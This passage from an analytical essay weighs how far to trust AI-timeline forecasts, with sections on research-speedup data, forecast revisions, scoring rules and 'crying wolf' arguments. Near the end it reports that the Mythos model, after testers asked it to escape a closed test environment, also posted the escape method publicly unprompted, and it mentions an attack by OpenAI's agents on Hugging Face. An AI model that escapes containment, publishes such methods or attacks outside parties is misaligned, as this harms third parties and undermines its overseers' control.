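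OpenAI's breakdown by type of work also supports caution. Agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to its research. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. That spending shows that researchers want the agents, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up the work.

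Better tests may not settle the disagreement soon. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose that every unit of progress helps researchers enough to produce another half unit, which produces a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it settles at that speed. In general, if each unit brings k further units, the pace rises to

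1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. An acceleration of 1.9 requires a k of only 0.47. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and progress keeps accelerating. One measurement of 1.9 can't distinguish weak feedback that has nearly finished its work from strong feedback that has just begun.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's results imply about each:

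1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capabilities seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.
2. **More labour produces more research, even with the same chips.** A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views, some of which he has seen economists endorse. A shortage could still appear later, which he had always considered more likely.
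3. **More research produces better AI.** Some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. He sees this as a small reason to expect more from each unit of research.

He concluded that AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He changed his view of what happens next only moderately, and called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". His reasoning still applies for readers who doubt METR's 80%. If AI did not cause most of the acceleration, the first link is weaker than he thinks, but something else has made AI easier to improve.

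Certain methods work only in very large models, so researchers with unlimited labour but no new data centres might also miss some discoveries. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

The next few models should provide a better test than the 2026 data did. If k is about 0.5 and the amount AI helps doesn't change further, Anthropic's index should keep rising at roughly its present rate. If the feedback is strong enough for an explosion, the index should start rising faster again, even if growth in computing power and staff doesn't speed up. Cotra expects that even keeping up the present pace will take more and more help from AI, because companies can't hire people fast enough to make up for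 ideas getting harder to find.

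## Judging forecasters who change their dates

After METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, several forecasters brought their dates forward within days, including some who had pushed them back only a year before. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but a revision is a fault if they could have predicted it from what they already knew, because then they should have made it sooner.

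### Revisions that average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and is waiting for a test result. The forecaster thinks a strong result is 80% likely if such an AI will exist by then, and 5% likely if it won't.

| Result | Chance of this result | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Weak | 80% | 5% | −15 points |

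If a forecaster at 20% has a 20% chance of moving up 60 points and an 80% chance of moving down 15, the average change is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 15 = 0. If the average were +5 points, the forecaster should already be at 25%. A single 60-point jump can therefore be reasonable, but a forecaster who keeps jumping upward has probably been starting too low.

This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed deadline, but median dates can drift predictably. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year that passes without the event moves the median a year later.

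### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has given dates for several milestones, so only dates in the same row of this table are comparable. Dates are medians unless otherwise noted.

| Milestone | Author | Apr 2025 | Jul–Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Aug 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level general AI (modal year) | Group | 2027 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
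| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | Dec 2030 | Mid-2029 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (group) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | Jan 2035 | Mid-2033 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (group) |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | – |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | – | – | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | – |
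| Automated Coder | Halstead | – | – | – | – | – | Jan 2029 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | – | – | By end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | – | – | – | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |

The two dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in April 2026 come from subtracting the year and a half by which the group reported moving.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the project published in early 2026, gives reasons for many of the earlier changes. Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him that much work would remain after AI reached top scores on benchmarks. Lifland moved to 2033 after corrections to the group's model and after METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. He moved to 2035 after seeing early results from the new model. Luisa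 Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the METR trial also influenced his move to 2029.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, after previously moving them later, because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one. Lifland did not, yet his date moved just as far. However, his date was more distant, and faster growth has more effect on a more distant date.

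The August change moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder by about seven months and Lifland's by about six, though Lifland and colleagues described it as slight. Some of the shift may reflect a change in what they were forecasting. They had never settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and in August they decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. That decision alone would make the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

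The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In the August post by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November change was much larger. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved about three years in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason, then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration puts the milestone before the end of 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity puts it in mid-2028.

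The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the group's existing model and keeping only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so it may be wrong, and the few simulations that fit may share its faults. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, so February 2027 deserves less weight than the dates from the simpler methods.

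### The dispute over 2027

In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of a story in The Guardian, reports that his team moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and predicted superintelligence in 2034.

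The AI Futures Project replied that such articles contained substantial errors. Several had compared the old modal year with a new median. Some had also mistaken the website's default forecast, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The closest comparison for coding uses Lifland's medians, which were 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and, by January 2026, early 2032 for the slightly easier Automated Coder. These delays were about half as long as the headlines implied.

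Kokotajlo and colleagues share the blame for the confusion. They added the note explaining that 2027 was their modal year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer", only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publishing the scenario. They later admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. On launch day, Astral Codex Ten added the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the summary below it put the explosion in 2027 without giving a probability. Rodriguez, a sympathetic interviewer, wrongly gave Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2027.

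One reader doubted that 2027 was even the modal year. In an online discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that most of the group's modes had been around 2027 or 2028. The reader answered that the group had found its "mode" by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and that this method makes the whole story too fast.

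Suppose three stages must happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18 months.

| Total time | Probability |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 22% |
| 30 months | 43% |
| 42 months | 29% |
| 54 months | 6% |

A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage will produce a scenario that takes 18 months, but the most likely total is 30 months. The size of the error depends on how uneven the odds are at each stage, and the authors also had separate forecasts to check their scenario against. But a scenario written one stage at a time will tend to be too fast whenever delays are more common than early arrivals.

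In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said people could debate whether the scenario's timeline was a median or a mode. He said the group had aimed for the most likely answer on the big questions, then filled in details it knew were unlikely. He thought the specific goals the group gave the scenario's AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A grader should therefore count a wrong detail of that kind as a much smaller failure than predicting the wrong decade.

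### Whether the dates just follow events

A critic could say that the group moved its dates later when AI progress looked slow and earlier when it looked fast, and can now claim to have been right either way. The April 2026 update had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Good forecasts should move in both directions, but the longer record gives more reason for concern. Lifland's median for general AI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each of those five changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been one in 16. This is mild evidence that he kept reacting too little, and that he could have guessed in 2022 or 2024 which way he would move next.

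Lifland sometimes changed his dates for reasons other than evidence about AI. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's older dates are harder to judge because they don't all concern the same event. His 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return". The project also worked out his 2018 median of 2070 from a 30% forecast for 2040.

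Kokotajlo's cut in the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, is the revision most open to the charge. Nobody can measure that requirement before an Automated Coder exists, so no result could have stopped him from lowering it. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, but that model's test results were already included in the faster trend. If it impressed him because its time horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice, but the cut was reasonable if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested.

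A grader can score every forecast for as long as the forecaster held it, which stops forecasters from taking credit for whichever date turns out best. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, lowers that to 15% after a year, then raises it to 60% a year later and keeps it there for a third year. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
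|---|---|---|
| 30%, 15% and 60%, averaged over three years | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The final 60% alone | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 40% for all three years | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the event happens, the final forecast looks excellent on its own, but this person did worse over the three years than someone who stayed at 40%. By the same method, if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland will deserve credit for November 2026 but a lower score for the months before it.

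### Other forecasters in November 2026

Mowshowitz thought the new dates were a move in the right direction, but that many people were making a change they should have made before. He asked whether they had really needed METR to visit before they believed what OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting about themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that anyone making a major update had previously made a mistake.

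That is too strong as a general rule, since the forecaster in the first example could jump 60 points without making a mistake. It is correct if METR's result was predictable, and there were signs that it was. In April the AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers expected automated research sooner than the project did, but it gave their view little weight. In August, Kokotajlo had assumed slower growth in coding uplift than Anthropic's surveys implied. But Mowshowitz himself writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He says he had made his major updates before the report. Readers could check this only against probabilities he had published by then. He also worried that some people were now overreacting.

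Christiano's statements support the charge that forecasters moved their dates too slowly, at least in his case. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was expecting slower progress, and that this was already true a year earlier. In 2023 he had told the same podcast that his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development.

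It is unclear how much of that change came in the autumn. According to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, in September he expected full automation of AI research in several months to several years. He gave no probabilities for that range, and it concerns a different milestone.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, but said that no quantitative model supports a figure and that any number is a subjective opinion. On the podcast he put the risk of losing control within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as giving a "reasonable chance" of a disaster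 within six months, which is less useful to a grader than these numbers.

Mother Jones also quotes Cotra as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She used "naively" because she was describing what a simple extrapolation gives, so a grader shouldn't record the statement as her own forecast. She agreed with a critic that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

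The people behind *AI 2027* also held different views. In June, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

Later in November, OpenAI published its own data. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's figures to argue that forecasters should move their dates later. Forecasters who moved their dates a long way because of one company's data should move them part of the way back in their next updates when a similar company's data point the other way, unless they can explain the difference.

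### Grading a forecast that assumes nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A conditional forecast like this can sound bolder than the forecaster's overall view. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If they think a slowdown is 30% likely, their overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Forecasters should publish the conditional chance, the overall chance, and the chance they give to a slowdown.

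If laboratories or governments slow AI development, the simplest rule is to cancel the forecast, as bookmakers do with bets on an abandoned match. But this can be unfair across many forecasts, because people are most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fastest.

Suppose AI would reach the milestone in 2027 in 60 of 100 possible futures if nobody intervened. Alarmed governments and companies intervene in 30 of those 60 futures, but in only 4 of the other 40. If the forecast is cancelled whenever they intervene, 66 futures remain, and AI reaches the milestone in 30 of them, or 45%. A forecaster who had said 60% would look overconfident, even though that was the correct probability without intervention.

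A better rule is to extend the deadline by the time lost. If every leading company stops frontier development for three months, a forecast for the end of 2027 should be judged at the end of March 2028. If they work at half speed for six months, the deadline also moves by three months. Cancelling the forecast makes sense only when the slowdown is so long or so hard to measure that nobody can estimate the time lost.

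Graders and forecasters need to agree in advance on what counts as a slowdown. OpenAI had already paused some training in September 2026, before the project issued its November forecast, so a similar pause by one company should not cancel that forecast. The August condition, that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, is too strict for grading because companies never develop as fast as they technically could. Someone other than the forecasters should decide whether a slowdown has happened, because Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, which would also keep their forecast from being judged wrong.

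Graders should still count evidence from before a slowdown began. If a slowdown starts in October 2027, they can check whether AI's contribution to research had been growing during the previous nine months as fast as a 2027 date required. If that contribution had stayed at its November 2026 level, the forecast was already failing before the slowdown.

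## Deciding how much a past record says about later forecasts

Graders have mostly checked forecasts about how fast AI would improve, how much money it would earn and how much computing power it would use. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. The June 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay still lists the explosion he expected between 2027 and 2029 as pending. Readers therefore have to decide how much success on the forecasts that can be checked should raise their trust in the forecast of an explosion.

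### Fast progress with and without an explosion

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a past record should affect confidence in later forecasts. For example, we can assign invented starting probabilities to three views of AI and assume that the evidence of recent years was ten times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress.

| View | Probability before | Chance of the evidence if the view is right | Product | Probability after |
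|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, with an explosion | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 | 36% |
| Fast progress, without an explosion | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 55% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 9% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.275. Slow progress loses most of its probability, and the probability of an explosion nearly doubles. But the odds between an explosion and fast progress without one stay at 2 to 3, because the evidence was equally likely under both.

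A reader who already expected fast progress should therefore change their estimate very little. If the starting probabilities had been 38%, 57% and 5%, the same evidence would have raised the chance of an explosion only to 40%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that when people become much more worried about AI each time a company releases an impressive model, their reaction makes sense only if they hadn't expected AI to get that good by then.

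Evidence raises the 2-to-3 odds only if it is more likely with an explosion coming than without one. Suppose Anthropic's capability index speeds up again next year, even though the company's computing power and staff grow no faster than before. Say this is 60% likely if an explosion is coming, 20% likely if progress is fast but no explosion is coming, and 2% likely if progress is slow. Seeing it would raise the chance of an explosion from 36% to 66%, and not seeing it would lower the chance to 22%. METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic is similar evidence, but feedback too weak for an explosion could also explain it.

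### Thirty-five grades from one history

The slow view failed on dozens of questions, but those questions were not separate tests, so the number of failures does not show that 0.05 is far too generous to it. Many of the 35 claims graded in the 2025 evaluation of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario depended on language models becoming popular products. If the public had ignored chatbots, his claims about users, revenue, hype and start-ups would probably have failed together.

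Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n claims have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry roughly as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent claims. With 35 claims and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8. With a correlation of 0.2 it is between 4 and 5, and with 0.5 it is about 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kokotajlo's scenario, but it is certainly above zero.

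Treating related claims as independent can greatly overstate the evidence a track record provides. Suppose a forecaster gets 35 claims right, each twice as likely to be true if progress is fast as if it is slow. If the claims were independent, together they would favour fast progress by 34 billion to one, but if they are worth only four and a half independent claims, the ratio is roughly 22 to one.

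Wrong forecasts also tend to share a cause. Kokotajlo's wrong forecasts about politics largely came from one mistaken assumption about how technology companies would moderate content. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Cotra all made forecasts about the same few years of the same industry. One surprise could have made all three look like bad forecasters.

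### Remembered forecasters and friendly graders

People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because so much of it came true. A little-known LessWrong user wrote a similar timeline for 2022 to 2025, which few people remember. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), the user admitted to having "failed a lot" but was pleasantly surprised by how much had turned out at least roughly right.

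Suppose 100 people write scenarios. One has real skill and an 80% chance of an impressive result, while each of the other 99 has a 5% chance of getting one by luck. About six people will do well, about five of them by luck. Readers who hear only about the successful scenarios should give each successful author a 14% chance of being the skilled one. If one of these authors does equally well with a second scenario, the chance rises to 72%.

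Forecasts that someone makes after becoming known are better evidence of skill than the ones that made them known, because readers picked the forecaster before seeing the result. Kokotajlo was already known when *AI 2027* came out. In 2025, real events moved at about 65% of the pace it predicted, which is respectable but less striking than the record of his 2021 scenario. Most of the boldest claims in *AI 2027* aren't due yet. Choosing which forecasts to count can also make a forecaster look worse, as with Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures.

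Many graders share the forecasters' outlook. Kokotajlo's own group grades *AI 2027*, and Harris wrote that *Situational Awareness* had influenced his thinking about timelines and risks. Both reported misses, but a sympathetic grader may still read a vague sentence generously, or prefer to grade predictions they expect to have succeeded over failures that have been forgotten. Harris gave the grading to an AI, and Cotra did the same with much of hers, but this may not remove the bias, since the models learned from text that includes these communities' writing.

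Graders also choose claims they can check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noticed that the project had rigorously graded predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody could grade the claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended. In the reader's view, such claims stay untestable until something goes badly wrong. A high score for *AI 2027* would therefore be weak evidence for its story of an AI that secretly works against its makers.

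### Catastrophes that spoil the scoring

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The forecast can be scored only if people survive, and in that case an honest forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0. A forecaster who cares only about scores should therefore always say 0%, so the usual scoring formulas no longer reward honesty. For the same reason, anyone who looks back at past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however high the risk was.

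Smaller catastrophes leave survivors, but they can still reverse a ranking of forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1997 about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave this a 5% chance within ten years, and other forecasters gave it 13%. The table shows their scores for what happened and for two imaginary histories. Lower scores are better.

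| History | Specialists, Brier | Others, Brier | Specialists, logarithmic | Others, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The specialists had the better record only because no war happened. They may have been right that the risk was low, or just lucky, and we can't tell which from a single run of history. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Similarly, any group that thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely will have the best record until one happens.

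### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can come true because people act on them. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that belief in a coming transformation by AI pressures companies and countries to get there first, which reinforces the belief. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge included such a race in his 1993 forecast because he thought people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines.

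Correct forecasts of spending and chip purchases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If investors pay for data centres because they expect an explosion, the spending shows what they believe, and they could be wrong. Money can speed up progress for a while, but it can't guarantee that each discovery will make the next one easier. Investors' enthusiasm alone could therefore make much of what *Situational Awareness* predicts come true without causing the explosion.

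A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the alarm had been unwarranted. Similarly, if little goes wrong in 2027 after OpenAI's pauses in 2026, that would be poor evidence that its agents had never been dangerous. But forecasters should get credit for a disaster that didn't happen only if they can point to a specific precaution and explain how it prevented a specific harm.

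### Crying wolf

Critics often accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf. They argue that its members raised alarms about earlier AI systems and nothing terrible happened, so people should ignore their alarms about the next ones.

A broader version covers all technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) accepts that each prediction of doom should be evaluated separately, but suggests that the large number of them and the similar ways they spread point to a common social pattern. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 recounts that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

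Scott Alexander answered the coffee comparison on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that anyone can find examples of false alarms, and anyone can find examples of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Critics can draw a lesson from history only if they show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander is right that single examples prove almost nothing. But a weaker version of Palladium's point still holds, because if alarming ideas spread easily whether or not they are true, the popularity of a fear is little evidence for it.

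GPT-2, a language model, is the favourite example of a false alarm about AI itself. In February 2019 OpenAI refused to release it because it was too good at producing disinformation, but by November OpenAI had released the full version. The student newspaper RubicOnline (2026) compares this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit access to Mythos. But OpenAI had warned about misuse and delayed the release as a precaution, so the lack of harm shows at most that OpenAI was too careful. Mythos had also behaved alarmingly in testing. When testers asked it to try to escape from a closed test environment and email a researcher, it succeeded, then posted details of the method on public websites unprompted.

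How much a false alarm should lower trust in the person who raised it depends on the probability they stated. The table compares someone who gives the same probability of disaster each time with someone who always says there is no risk, assuming a reader trusts them equally at the start.

| Stated chance of disaster each time | Trust in the warner after 1 safe outcome | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
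| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Someone who predicts a disaster with certainty loses all credibility the first time it doesn't happen. Yudkowsky's early warning about nanotechnology came close to that certainty, but the technology never arrived, so the warning was never tested. Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked for an AI danger prediction that had clearly failed, with a link or at least a name, but got no clear source. A proposal to test a model isn't a prediction that it will cause a disaster, though people often cite proposals to regulate models above a certain size as failed predictions.

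In another reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient survives each dose, decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks AI is similar because systems must become dangerous at some level of power, and nobody knows which level. He contrasts this with a pundit who says before every election that the winning party will abolish democracy. That danger need not grow with each election, so after repeated failed predictions a listener should return to their original estimate of it.

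The drug comparison works only if the danger rises with capability, which many sceptics deny. It also doesn't justify repeating the same warning indefinitely. If someone gives each new model a 10% chance of causing a disaster, five safe models in a row would be unsurprising, with a probability of 59%. Thirty in a row would have a probability of only 4%, and by then the forecaster should have lowered the estimate.

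In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She wants people to score warnings as part of a long record instead of treating a single unfulfilled one as a disgrace. A commenter replied that the shepherd has more to lose than the neighbours. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for the neighbours as a wasted trip, they should come when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, while the shepherd will call whenever it is above 1%. After enough false alarms, the neighbours will stop coming, even for a real wolf.

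AI safety researchers who call for a delay in AI development don't bear most of the losses it would cause, which is a problem for the field. If they give a probability, such as 5%, instead of an unqualified warning, other people can decide for themselves how to respond, and the researchers can keep their trust if the danger doesn't appear.

*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises a more cynical objection when it points out that calling a product too dangerous to release is excellent marketing. That is a good reason to discount a company's praise of its own model's powers, but it doesn't explain away harm to outsiders. Hugging Face had nothing to gain from inventing the attack by OpenAI's agents, and it disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

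### Whether forecasting skill carries over

A forecaster could have a long record that was graded fairly and still have no special insight into an event that has never happened. Armstrong and Sotala list several conditions in which experts tend to judge well, including quick feedback, repeated tasks and problems that can be broken into parts. Forecasts of next year's AI test scores now meet most of these conditions, but the first intelligence explosion would be a unique event.

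*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* acknowledges that some reliance on short-range records is hard to avoid, because few forecasters see how their long-range forecasts turned out. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* (2023) is stricter, arguing that forecasters should have conclusive evidence of their accuracy before using long-term forecasts to advise policymakers. Under that rule, nobody could use forecasts to prepare for a fast-approaching danger, but policymakers would still have to assume something about how likely it was.

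The study by Tetlock and colleagues provides some of the little direct evidence on long-range forecasting skill. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists in proliferation did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and kept an advantage over the full 25 years. When they called an event more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and accuracy on borders declined two and a half times as fast as accuracy on nuclear weapons.

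The samples were very small, with only 11 proliferation specialists among the 34 forecasters in 1997, and people spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, whereas an intelligence explosion would be extremely fast.

One explanation they consider is that the science behind building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. If so, expertise should help more with forecasts of computing power and training costs, where the engineering is well known, than with forecasts of takeoff, where researchers still disagree about how much additional research better AI will produce. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that disagreement about AI's long-term effects has more to do with people's views of history than with technical facts. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated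 from the growth of coal production and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. He could have forecast the next year's coal output accurately and still made that mistake.

Results so far from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament show almost no link between short-run accuracy and views on existential risk. The next batch of questions is due in 2030, which may be too late to help with forecasts for 2027.

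Graders can learn more by scoring the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having a nuclear weapon within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it survives, while the other reverses those numbers. They would get the same score on the final forecast, although they disagree sharply about both steps. Forecasters of an explosion could publish a separate probability for each link in Davidson's feedback loop, from better AI to more research and back to better AI.

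Tetlock and colleagues also want opponents to take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to get wrong, and to say beforehand how much each result would change their minds. People who expect an explosion and people who expect fast progress without one could do this now, using questions about the next few models.

Doubts about forecasting skill don't make an explosion unlikely. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that AI's future is radically uncertain and, as Alexander reads him, treats this as a reason for calm. Alexander replies that when people have no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon". The same uncertainty undermines confident predictions that the explosion will come in 2027. A reader who trusts nobody's judgment about unprecedented events still has to choose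 starting odds between an explosion and fast progress without one, and the forecasters' records so far help little with that choice.
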